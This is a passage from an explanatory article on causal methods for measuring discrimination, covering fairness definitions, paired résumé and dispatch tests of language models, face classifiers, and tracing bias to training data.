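One third of the men at the easier department are committed and two thirds are undecided, so it admits (1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 65%) = 60% of them. All the women there are committed, and it admits 50% of them. The same arithmetic gives 20% for men and 10% for women at the harder department. These rates are the same as before, so the formula again attributes 10 points to direct discrimination, even though there is none and all 30 points come through the choice of department.

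The error can also go the other way. Suppose there are the same three kinds of applicant, but the department makes no difference to anyone's chances. The university admits 60% of the men and 50% of the women who are set on the easier subject, 20% of the men and 10% of the women who are set on the harder one, and 60% of the undecided men and 10% of the undecided women. These rates produce the same records as before, but the whole gap is now direct.

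A sensitivity analysis works out how much an unrecorded cause of a given strength would change the answer. Suppose that being a woman lowers every applicant's chances by the same amount. Suppose also that, among applicants of the same sex, the undecided do k points better than the committed at the easier department and k points worse at the harder one. Then:

Direct effect = 10 − (2/3)k points

At k = 0 this is the original estimate, and at k = 15 the direct effect disappears. If interviews or school records show that k is at most 6, an analyst can conclude that at least 6 of the 30 points are direct. If k is negative, the direct effect is larger than the original estimate. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, also point to methods for bounding an effect when there may be hidden confounders. The result is a range whose width depends on knowledge from outside the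 dataset.

### A pay gap divided into three

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the method to 2018 census data on US government employees. Men earned about $14,000 more a year than women. The confounders are age, race and nationality, and the mediators are marital and family status, education and information about the job.

| Part of the gap | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
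| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

The parts sum to $13,431, close to the rounded gap. The paper's formula subtracts the last figure, which would give $16,781, so the sign of that figure is probably wrong. On these estimates, differences in age, race and nationality slightly narrow the gap, and the largest part of it doesn't pass through any of the recorded mediators.

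Plečko and Bareinboim call the direct part evidence of disparate treatment, which is a stronger claim than the data support. An effect counts as direct if it bypasses the mediators in the dataset. If women had fewer years in their current grade and the census did not record this, the resulting difference in pay would count as direct. The margins of error cover sampling error, so a larger sample would shrink them without correcting this mistake.

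The figures describe pay set by people and institutions. Learning all three parts of the gap would help a model predict this pay, and researchers can then run the same calculation on its predictions. A model's developers at least know which inputs it receives, whereas a researcher studying a manager's decisions has to guess what information the manager had.

### Which paths count as discrimination

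Kilbertus and colleagues offer two ways to decide which paths are acceptable. In the first, a sceptic treats every path from the group to the decision as suspect, and calls it unresolved discrimination, unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, meaning one that people accept can legitimately depend on the group. At the invented university, 10 points of the 30-point gap are unresolved discrimination if department choice is a resolving variable, and all 30 are if it isn't.

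Under a more benevolent view, every path is acceptable except those through a specified proxy, such as a first name or the language spoken at home. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if intervening to change the proxy's value would not change the distribution of the predictor's scores. One advantage of this definition is that a name is much easier to change than a person's race or sex, and researchers disagree about whether race and sex can be causes in a diagram at all.

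Deleting the proxy from the inputs may not remove its effect on the score. Suppose that attending a women's college lowers an applicant's keyword score by 2 points, because the keywords come from men's résumés, and that the screener multiplies the keyword score by 3. Attending the college then lowers the applicant's final score by 6 points, even if the screener never receives the college's name. To cancel the effect, the screener must receive the name and add 6 points for it. In the linear case that Kilbertus and colleagues work out, the weight on the proxy must equal minus the product of the proxy's effect on the other input and the weight on that input.

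Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. Under their definition, a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with all the effects that membership would have had on them. This matches a common intuition about discrimination, but Plečko and Bareinboim raise three objections to the definition.

First, two opposing effects can cancel out. Suppose that women at a company perform one unit better than men on average, and that the company pays one unit of salary per unit of performance but adds one unit to every man's salary. On average, a woman would have earned the same had she been a man, because her lower performance would have offset the bonus. The company passes the test while paying women less than men for the same performance.

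Second, the definition leaves out spurious differences. Lenders have rejected applicants because of where they live, and neighbourhood may correlate with race for historical reasons without being an effect of any one applicant's race. The third objection is practical, since a researcher needs the full equations to apply the test, and Kusner and colleagues do require them. For example, a woman who performs one unit above the average for women might, as a man, have performed one unit above the average for men, or one unit below it. If performance is spread symmetrically around each average, both possibilities produce the same records, but what she would have earned differs between them.

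Path-specific fairness requires people to judge each causal path separately, and removes only the effects along paths they consider unfair. It can allow sex to affect salary through education while forbidding a direct effect. This is close to how American law treats business necessity, and it avoids the cancelling effects in the salary example. Kilbertus and colleagues think judging every path is tedious in practice, and prefer to label a few variables as proxies or resolving variables.

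### Closing the gap without removing its causes

Many methods for training fair models force the raw gap to zero regardless of the causal paths behind it. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the invented university, which trains a model on its past decisions. The model predicts admission rates of 60% and 20% for men and 50% and 10% for women. If the developers require equal averages, the most accurate solution is to subtract 15 percentage points from every man's prediction and add 15 to every woman's. The predictions become 45% and 5% for men and 65% and 25% for women, with an average of 35% for each sex.

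The gap is gone, but within each department the model now favours women by 20 points, whereas the university favoured men by 10. This direct effect offsets the 20 points that women still lose through their choice of department.

The Fair Prediction Theorem of Plečko and Bareinboim generalises the point. They draw the coefficients of a linear model at random and find the most accurate linear predictor with no gap. The probability that its direct, indirect and spurious effects are all exactly zero is zero, because requiring no gap fixes only their sum. There is also a margin around zero, depending on the number of variables, that contains all three effects with probability at most a quarter.

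The theorem covers linear models and does not quantify the effects that remain, which could be small. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore tested three established methods on the COMPAS data: reweighting the training data, adding a constraint during training, and adjusting the predictions afterwards. All three greatly reduced the racial gap, but the separate effects did not reliably go to zero.

Removing the paths themselves usually lowers accuracy more. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim measure this loss for each path as the increase in the model's prediction error. The table shows these measurements for the university example. Error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the actual decision (1 or 0). Positive effects favour men.

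| Model | Direct effect, in points | Effect through department, in points | Gap, in points | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.1750 |
| Zero gap only | −20 | 20 | 0 | 0.1975 |
| No direct effect | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.1775 |
| Neither effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |

Removing the direct effect first adds 0.0025 to the error, and then removing the effect through department adds 0.0500. In the opposite order, removing the effect through department adds 0.0400 and removing the direct effect adds 0.0125. Plečko and Bareinboim handle this dependence on order by averaging over the possible orders, which gives 0.0075 for the direct effect and 0.0450 for the effect through department. Per point of gap closed, removing the effect through department adds three times as much error as removing the direct effect.

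A court weighing business necessity could use such figures, because they show what an employer would lose by removing a particular causal path. Plečko and Bareinboim report that fairness and accuracy were almost always in tension on real datasets too, but they measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the university's past decisions were biased, part of the measured loss in accuracy from removing the direct effect arises only because the model no longer imitates those decisions.

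### Stories written by language models

A language model can produce several related facts about a person at once, so a gap can arise in each of them. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) considers an analyst who needs invented job applicants to test an employment service. The analyst gives a model an age and a sex and asks for a story that includes the person's education, job and salary. The model generates the person's education, which also mediates the effect of sex on salary.

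The method makes most of these choices outside the language model. It first identifies the variables in the request and estimates from survey data how they occur together in the population. It then obtains a causal diagram, and the analyst selects which effects to remove. The software adjusts the data one variable at a time, in causal order, and draws a complete set of values for the invented person. The language model then writes a story around those values.

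The researchers tested four models, with 4 billion to 31 billion parameters, on three American surveys and one synthetic population. Another language model extracted the facts from the stories. The table shows the average size of each effect on the final variable in each dataset, such as salary or diabetes, before and after the researchers removed all three effects.

| | Survey or synthetic data, in points | Stories, in points |
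|---|---|---|
| Gap | 6.56 | 0.54 |
| Direct effect | 6.82 | 0.40 |
| Indirect effect | 2.62 | 0.20 |
| Spurious effect | 2.98 | 0.07 |

The small gap in the stories is therefore not the result of large effects cancelling out. In the synthetic population, the gap in low salaries fell from 9.27 points to 4.15 when the researchers allowed effects through education. A partial drop is expected if education accounts for part of the gap.

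The four models gave very similar results, but this is weak evidence about the models themselves, because the software had already chosen the facts and the extracted facts matched the chosen ones at least 98.7% of the time. The experiment shows that language models can write up data that has been corrected for them, but not why a model produces a gap when it chooses the facts itself.

For the three surveys, Okanović and colleagues used the same diagram to remove the effects and to check that they were gone, so a mistake in the diagram could go undetected. They knew the true causes only in the synthetic population, and they left the consequences of a wrong diagram to future work.

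### Who draws the diagram

Plečko and Bareinboim want social scientists, policymakers and other experts to help draw the causal diagram. Okanović and colleagues take it from a curated collection or use a language model to draft one, and they warn that an expert may need to correct the draft. Either way, someone has to decide what role each variable has in the diagram, and that decision can change the conclusion.

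Suppose an analyst of the invented university treats department as a confounder instead of a mediator. The direct effect is still 10 points, but the other 20 now count as spurious. If the analyst also decides that spurious differences are not discriminatory, as in the example about government pay, they would dismiss two thirds of the gap because of where department sits in the diagram. A sensitivity analysis for hidden causes would not reveal the problem, since nothing is missing from the data.

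Real variables can be just as hard to classify as confounders or mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder, which by their definition is not affected by group membership. But where landlords and lenders have turned Black families away, race has affected where people live, so zip code is a mediator. The classification may differ between cities, or depend on whether the race in question is the applicant's own or their grandparents'.

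Drawing the diagram makes such disagreements easier to have, because an employer and a plaintiff can argue about one particular arrow. Sometimes they can find evidence about it, for example by asking applicants how they chose a department. The applicants' records alone will not settle the argument, however many there are, because the Standard Fairness Model connects every pair of boxes and is therefore compatible with any pattern of association among them.

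## Experiments that change one thing in the input

A paired test measures how an applicant's name affects a screening model. The researcher runs the model on the same résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and any consistent difference in the output is the effect of the name. The test doesn't require a causal diagram, and an outsider can run it without seeing the training data or the model's internals.

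Social scientists developed the method to study people. In the best-known example, reported in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Half had names common among white Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and half had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. The researchers assigned the names at random, so better résumés were no more likely to have white names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. In the larger experiment by Kline and colleagues, the gap was about 2 percentage points.

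Bertrand and Mullainathan compared different résumés and relied on a large sample to even out the differences between them, because sending an employer the same résumé under two names would have aroused suspicion.

### The estimate and its margin of error

Let D(A) be the model's decision on a case with signal A, and D(B) its decision on the same case with signal B, where 1 means pass and 0 means reject. For n cases:

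Paired-test estimate = (1/n) × Σ [D(A) − D(B)]

Suppose a researcher tests an invented screener on 1,000 résumés. The screener passes 470 of them under both names and rejects 470 under both. It passes 40 only under the man's name and 20 only under the woman's. The estimate is (40 − 20)/1,000, or 2 points in favour of men. The margin of error depends on s, the standard deviation of the 1,000 differences:

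95% margin = 1.96 × s/√n

Here s is 0.244 and the margin is 1.5 points, so the effect is probably between 0.5 and 3.5 points. If the researcher had put men's names on 1,000 résumés and women's names on a different 1,000, the margin would have been about 4.4 points, too wide to detect an effect of 2 points. Pairing narrows the margin because both versions of each résumé have the same quality, which cancels out when they are compared.

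Language models often choose tokens partly at random, so the same CV can get different results on different runs. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, a 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that identical CVs received different scores from the same algorithm. A researcher can average several runs, or set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token each time. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, used a temperature of zero and ran each condition once. Running each condition once saves money, but an employer's product may use a different temperature.

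Extra runs are a poor substitute for extra cases. With r runs per case:

Squared standard error = (variance between cases)/n + (variance between runs)/(n × r)

Suppose the effect varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 10 points, and random variation in a single pair of runs has a standard deviation of 20 points. With 1,500 pairs of runs, a researcher could test 50 résumés 30 times each and estimate the average effect with a standard error of 1.5 points. Testing 1,500 résumés once each would reduce the standard error to 0.6 points.

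When a model compares two applicants directly, their order can matter more than their sex. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, chose the woman over the man 54.8% of the time, but chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. If a test always listed the man first, this habit would look like a bias about sex, so researchers need to use both orders equally often.

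In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then presented each pair again with the names swapped. All the models chose women more often. But when they rated the CVs one at a time, men and women received almost the same average scores. The two results are compatible because even a tiny preference can decide many choices when a model has to pick one candidate.

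### Separating the writing of a résumé from its scoring

Applicants use language models to write résumés, and employers use them to screen the results, so a model can treat women differently at either stage. *Automating Inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, tested both. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that six models each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 American occupations, 35,280 in total. The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2. The researchers assigned the applicant's sex at random and kept the other instructions the same.

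The models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex from the résumés. A classifier trained on the remaining text correctly identified whether a résumé was for a man or a woman 81% of the time.

If women's résumés then get lower scores, the reason could be this wording or the model's response to the applicant's stated sex. To separate the two, the researchers also had models score the same résumé with the stated sex changed. An invented example, with scores out of 100, shows the logic:

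| Résumé written for | Score when the applicant is a man | Score when the applicant is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| A man | 80 | 78.5 |
| A woman | 79 | 77 |

Changing only the stated sex on a man's résumé lowers the score by 1.5 points, which is the direct effect. Changing only the wording lowers it by 1 point, which is the indirect effect. Changing both lowers it by 3 points, because the stated sex makes a slightly larger difference to résumés written for women. The score of 78.5 corresponds to Pearl's Y(1, M(0)). Nobody can observe this quantity for a human applicant, but a researcher can produce it for a model by changing the stated sex in the file.

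In the real experiment, both the wording and the stated sex affected scores. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where they hold more than 80%. These differences cancelled out, so the average gap across all occupations was close to zero, much as pooling hid the gaps in the pymetrics data.

A small difference in scores can affect many applicants near a cut-off. When the researchers simulated shortlisting in the occupations with the fewest women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to be selected. When the input showed the applicant's sex, the models recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186.

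In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says he thinks the opposing effects explain why earlier studies disagreed. That is plausible for some of the studies, since testing the same model on engineering jobs and on nursing jobs could give opposite results. It doesn't easily explain why the models Rozado tested preferred women across many professions. The models tested also changed between studies. A working paper from the same research project, which Elass summarises, had found that models discriminated against women, and did so more when they both wrote and screened the applications.

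The researchers also changed the instructions. Asking the models to be neutral made little difference, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. When the models received more detail about education and experience, the wording of men's and women's résumés became more similar, but the scores were still biased.

Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the experiments were in English, used the American labour market as their reference and did not follow real applicants. They show how these models respond to a change in the applicant's sex under test conditions, but not how many women have lost interviews.

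### What else a name signals

The PNAS researchers repeated the pay test using men's and women's names instead of stating the applicant's sex. Five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. This may be because a name conveys more than the applicant's sex, or indicates sex less clearly than a direct statement.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) changes only the names on résumés, and describes this as avoiding confounding variables. This method does avoid confounding from the rest of the résumé, because both versions list the same jobs and qualifications. But a first name can suggest age, social class, religion or immigration history as well as gender. Changing the name changes all these signals at once, and repeating the test cannot separate them.

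Suppose an invented screener passes applicants at these rates:

| Name suggests | Middle-class background | Working-class background |
|---|---|---|
| White applicant | 50% | 46% |
| Black applicant | 48% | 44% |

A researcher who compares middle-class white names with working-class Black names will find a gap of 6 points, of which only 2 come from race and 4 from class.

In the United States, a name can signal class as well as race, because Black mothers with less education have been more likely to choose distinctively Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to compare the education of mothers who had chosen each name. Within each racial group, names associated with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks, which makes class a less likely explanation for their result. But callback rates varied greatly between names, from about 2% for Aisha to almost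 10% for Ebony, which was higher than the rate of about 8% for Emily. Some of this variation is chance, since each name appeared on a limited number of résumés, but using only one or two names per group could still give misleading results.

To separate the effect of race from that of class, researchers can use many names, including names from different social backgrounds in each racial group. They can then compare Black and white names of similar class, and treat differences between individual names as another source of error. In 2017, the sociologist Michael Gaddis asked people to guess race from names, and found that they were less likely to recognise a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers had often chosen it. A comparison restricted to middle-class names may therefore show a smaller gap because those names signal race less clearly. Researchers can check how well people recognise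 each name, but a language model may not associate names with race in the same way as those people.

Stating the applicant's race or sex directly, instead of signalling it with a name, avoids most of the other information a name carries. It also makes the test less natural, since American applicants don't normally state their race on a résumé. A model may detect that the request is about fairness and answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that results can also change when researchers add realistic details about the employer.

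Pronouns are a good compromise for testing the effect of sex, because they occur naturally in many documents and indicate little about class. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment by Sam Rickman with 617 real records of people in long-term care. Rickman changed only the pronouns and other gendered terms and asked language models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's cognitive decline and risk of fractures in objective language, but more often described the same problems in women as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this difference.

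### Writing style and dialect

Many systems receive a user's writing but not the user's name or sex. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether models respond to features that linguists have found more often in women's English. These include hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" in place of "I".

GPT-4 rewrote each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with more of the features associated with women and one with fewer. Three people compared a sample of 60 rewritten requests with the originals, and a majority judged that 57 were still requests for the same thing. The rewritten requests seemed a little less realistic than real ones, with an average rating of 3.84 out of 5 compared with 4.37.

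Four models then answered the requests. Requests in the style associated with women generally produced simpler and less formal documents, and the effects were clearest in emails and job applications. The documents' politeness did not differ significantly, even though the requests in that style contained many more polite expressions. Adding men's or women's names to the requests had no effect, so a paired test that changed only the name would have missed the effect of style.

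The models may have copied the style of the request. To check, Van Koevering and Field measured how well features of a request, such as its readability, predicted the same features of the answer. The strongest relationship explained 34% of the variation, and they concluded that copying could not account for the results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the difference between the two styles may itself explain only a small part of the variation. They also tested whether hedges and similar features carried over into the answers, and found that these could account for only part of a few of the effects.

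The results are about a writing style, which anyone can use. To estimate the effect on women as a group, a researcher would also need to know how often women and men write this way when they use a model. If a style lowered the formality of an answer by 10 points, and 30% of women and 20% of men used it, the average gap between women and men from this cause would be 1 point. In one collection of real conversations with chatbots, hedges appeared in 5.1% of full sentences and tag questions in 0.66%, so requests that combine all these features may be unusual. The effect may also not be harmful, since a simpler email may be better.

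Valentin Hofmann and colleagues ran a similar experiment on race in 2024. They gave models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked them to judge the speakers. In an invented murder trial where the only evidence was a short statement by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% of cases with standard English. When the models had to choose between a life sentence and death, they chose death in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The researchers never mentioned race to the models, so tests with explicit racial labels could have missed this bias.

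Those models date from 2019 to 2023, and the numbers may be very different for current ones. The design also has the same limitation as tests with names, because African American English can suggest class, region and informality as well as race. A researcher can add informal white speech, or the speech of another region, as a comparison. If the model treats African American English worse than other informal English, informality alone cannot explain the result.

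### Emergency calls

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of people affect how urgently a model would send the police. The researchers wrote 15 emergency calls, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Eleven models assigned each call a priority from 1 (needs only a telephone report) to 5 (needs specialised personnel at once). Each model received each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, which gave 19,800 outputs.

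In one call, a man leaves a backpack at a subway station and walks away quickly. One version includes a sign of his religion, such as Islamic dress or a Muslim name, and the other does not. The researchers measured the effect of the sign by subtracting the average priority a model gave the version without it from the average it gave the version with it. If a model gave the call an average priority of 3.5 with the sign and 3 without it, the effect would be half a level.

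Group signals affected the priority when it was unclear how serious a call was, but the effect largely disappeared when the facts made the priority clear. Religious appearance had the largest effect, followed by sex and then race. Sex had a much larger effect in Mandarin, while race had a larger effect in English. In several calls, the effect was the opposite of the stereotype.

The models may use group membership as evidence when they have little other information. Alternatively, a model could respond to this signal in every call but change its answer only in the ambiguous ones. A hostage situation with confirmed casualties may already have priority 5, so no signal can raise it further. Lower on the scale, a slight change in how dangerous a call seems will alter the priority only if the call was already close to the boundary between two levels. The caller gets the same response under either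 explanation, but the difference matters to anyone trying to remove the bias from the model.

In the calls about race, one version mentions "a Black man" and the other gives no racial description. Any description gives the police more information, so it might raise the priority whatever the person's race. A third version with "a white man" would separate the effect of race from the effect of adding a description. The calls about religion have the same weakness, but those about sex don't, because one version has a man and the other a woman. The comparison between languages is also imperfect, because the translator replaced American streets and institutions with Chinese ones.

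The study is smaller than its number of outputs suggests. Each type of signal appeared in only five calls. Guey and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, and the 30 runs of each version used just ten pairs of opening and closing phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", so many of the runs were probably near copies of each other. The significance tests treated the runs as independent, and so may overstate how certain the results are. To test whether the pattern about ambiguity holds generally, adding calls would help more than adding runs.

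### Changing a face

Gender Shades tested commercial software on photographs of real people, who differ in much more than skin tone. Two later studies tried to change skin tone alone.

In 2018, Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM changed the skin colour in photographs and ran a classifier on them. The change had little effect on whether the classifier identified a person as male or female. When they cropped out the hair, the racial gap in accuracy remained. They suggested that the classifier relied on the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and treated make-up as a strong sign of a woman.

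In 2020, Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues made synthetic faces with an image generator that turned a list of numbers into a face. They asked people to rate many of these faces for skin tone, age, hair length and other features, and used the ratings to work out how to adjust the numbers to change one feature without changing the others. They then produced series of matched faces, such as the same woman with progressively darker skin, and had people check that the changes had worked.

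When the researchers compared error rates across photographs of real people, they found gaps by both sex and skin colour. In the experiment with matched faces, the errors depended on sex, hair length, age and facial hair, but skin colour no longer seemed to be a cause. For example, if darker-skinned women in the photographs more often had short hair, a classifier that mistook short-haired women for men would produce a gap by skin colour without responding to skin colour itself.

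If hair length contributes to the gap, adding photographs of women with short hair might reduce it more than adding darker skin tones to the same range of hairstyles. Hair length would not excuse the gap, since the software would still misclassify darker-skinned women more often. The two studies reached different conclusions about the role of hair, perhaps because they tested different classifiers and one removed hair while the other changed its length.

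Synthetic faces can also differ in unintended ways. The generator learned from photographs in which skin tone is correlated with other features, so adjusting skin tone may also slightly change the lighting or the shape of the nose. People can check the images for such changes, but a classifier may respond to details they miss.

### Finding where an effect came from

A paired test that finds no effect of a name does not rule out bias through other parts of the application. If a screener responds only to words such as "women's", which Amazon's models reportedly marked down, swapping the names will change nothing, and women will still get lower scores. The PNAS study's classifier could infer the applicant's sex from wording alone, so a screening model may be able to do the same. An auditor therefore needs to measure the overall score gap between men and women among real applicants, as well as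 run the paired test. Auditors cannot run the name test on some systems. Pymetrics, for example, scores the results of games, which contain no name to swap.

When a test does find an effect, it does not show where the effect came from. Carrasco Farré says the models in the PNAS study learned from a labour market that is not neutral, and so mirror it. The pattern across occupations fits this explanation, but occupations with few women also differ from others in pay, physical demands and technical content, and the researchers could not assign women to occupations at random. The models could have learned the pattern from web text in pretraining, or from the people who rated their answers in post-training.

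Comparing models does not establish the cause either. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* attributes the difference between Gemma and Llama 3 to one model's training choices, but the two differ in several ways, as do the models that Gao and colleagues compared.

The test also does not show how the signal acts inside the model. A name might change the score because the model represents the applicant as a woman, because it associates the name with a social class, or for both reasons.

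## Experiments that change the training data or the training target

Carrasco Farré explains the PNAS results by saying that the models mirror the labour market they learned from. This is a claim about training data, and a researcher can test such a claim by changing the data and retraining the model. If the bias shrinks when the stereotyped text is removed, that text was one of its causes.

### Two sets of training runs

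In the ideal experiment, the researcher trains two copies of a model on datasets that differ in only one property, such as how often the text calls engineers "she". The amount of text, its order and the training settings stay the same. The effect of the property is the difference between the two models' bias scores.

One run on each dataset is rarely enough, because training involves random choices, such as the model's starting parameters, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models that differed only in their seed, and found that scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 percentage points. Fixing the seed may not remove the variation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point, on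 the same text in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute this to how the computation is spread across processors.

The researcher therefore has to repeat both conditions. With n runs on each dataset, and a standard deviation of s between runs:

Effect = average score with the edited data − average score with the original data

Standard error = √(2s²/n)

Suppose that s is 4 points and the edit lowers the bias score by 3 points. With one run on each dataset, the standard error is 5.7 points, which is too large to detect the effect. With 20 runs on each, the researcher trains 40 models to test one property, and the standard error falls to 1.3 points. The 95% margin is then 2.5 points, just small enough to detect the effect.

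### Tracing a bias score to documents

An experiment of this kind tests a property that somebody already suspects. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) instead asked which documents in a collection were responsible for a bias in word embeddings. This older technique gives each word a fixed list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. One collection the researchers used contained 20 years of New York Times articles.

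Their bias score was the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares science words and arts words. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way. For each science or arts word:

Association = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

The score compares the two sets of words:

Score = (average association of science words − average association of arts words) ÷ standard deviation of all the associations

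Suppose two science words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words have −0.02 and −0.06. The averages differ by 0.12 and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.073, so the score is 0.12 / 0.073, or about 1.6. A positive score means that the science words are closer to the male words than the arts words are. The New York Times embeddings scored 1.14 on average.

Brunet and colleagues defined a document's contribution as the change in the score when it is removed:

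Contribution = score with the document − score after training without it

Training a new embedding for every article would take far too long. The researchers therefore used influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates the result of retraining. They applied it to GloVe, a method that fits word vectors to a table of how often words occur near each other:

1. Train the embedding once on the whole collection.
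2. Subtract one document's word pairs from the table.
3. For each word in the bias test that occurs in the document, estimate where its vector would have ended up without the document.
4. Recalculate the bias score with the new vectors, and subtract it from the original score.

The third step uses the slope of the training error, which shows how fast the error changes as the vector moves, and its curvature, which shows how fast the slope changes:

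New vector ≈ old vector − (slope without the document − slope with it) ÷ curvature

The same formula works if we fit a single number to 100 measurements by minimising the sum of squared errors. The best fit is their average, say 5, where the slope of the sum is zero. If we remove a measurement of 9, the slope at 5 becomes 8. The curvature of the original sum is 200, so the estimate is 5 − 8/200 = 4.96. The exact average of the remaining 99 measurements is 4.9596. The estimate is close because removing one measurement in a hundred makes little difference, and it would be worse if we removed half of them.

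For word vectors, the curvature is a matrix, and dividing by it means multiplying by its inverse. The full matrix for GloVe would be too large to use. Brunet and colleagues therefore held the model's other parameters fixed, so that they could calculate each word's new vector separately.

They then checked the estimates by removing articles and retraining. The effect of a single article is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs, so they removed sets of articles and trained several embeddings on the rest. The estimates closely tracked the measured changes, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every set-up, although they understated the change when the bias reversed direction. Removing the articles selected by the method made a significant difference in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for randomly chosen articles.

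The researchers also trained a second kind of embedding, word2vec, without the 10,000 articles that had contributed most to the bias in GloVe. These articles were less than 1% of the collection, but removing them lowered the bias score from 1.35 to 0.11, so their effect was not limited to GloVe. The new embeddings solved analogies about as well as before.

Many of the articles had plausible effects. Obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, almost all men, were among the articles that increased the bias. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced it. But many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. A few articles can greatly change a rare word's vector, and the score averages over only a few words. Part of the fall from 1.35 to 0.11 may therefore come from a handful of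 rare words, with less change in how the embedding represents women and science in general.

### Finding the documents behind a language model's answers

The shortcut that made GloVe manageable does not work for a language model, because the same parameters process every word and cannot be adjusted one word at a time. Checking an estimate as Brunet and colleagues did would also require pretraining the model again for each set of documents.

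Nadkarni and colleagues tested a simpler approach: searching for documents that resemble a question and assuming that the model learned the answer from them. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers have published the pretraining text and many intermediate versions, and chose multiple-choice questions that a model had only just learned to answer. They took the text that the model had been trained on immediately beforehand, replaced the documents that best matched the questions, and repeated that stretch of training. If those documents were entirely responsible for the model's correct answers, accuracy should have fallen to the level of always guessing the most common answer.

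| Questions | Model size, in parameters | Original text | Without documents matched by wording | Without documents matched by a neural network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
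| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Replacing the documents matched by wording removed between 22% and 66% of the model's advantage over guessing. Replacing those matched by the neural network, which is supposed to match documents by meaning, removed less of it in every case. The model may have learned the rest from earlier text, or from relevant documents that the searches missed.

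These questions are about facts. A stereotype is likely to be harder to trace, because it may be spread over millions of documents that never state it. Removing a whole source is easier but gives mixed results. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from Reddit. The models trained without it showed less gender bias on two tests, but their racial bias was higher on one of the tests and lower on the other.

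### Swapping pronouns

Editing text can isolate a property better than deleting text can. In counterfactual data augmentation, researchers add a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "he is an engineer" also appears as "she is an engineer". If a collection has 900 sentences that use "he" for an engineer and 100 that use "she", the enlarged collection has 1,000 of each, and the occupation no longer predicts the pronoun.

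Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, made a cruder edit to the pretraining of four language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They started from a saved version of each model and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the total, with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also did this over the last 21% of training.

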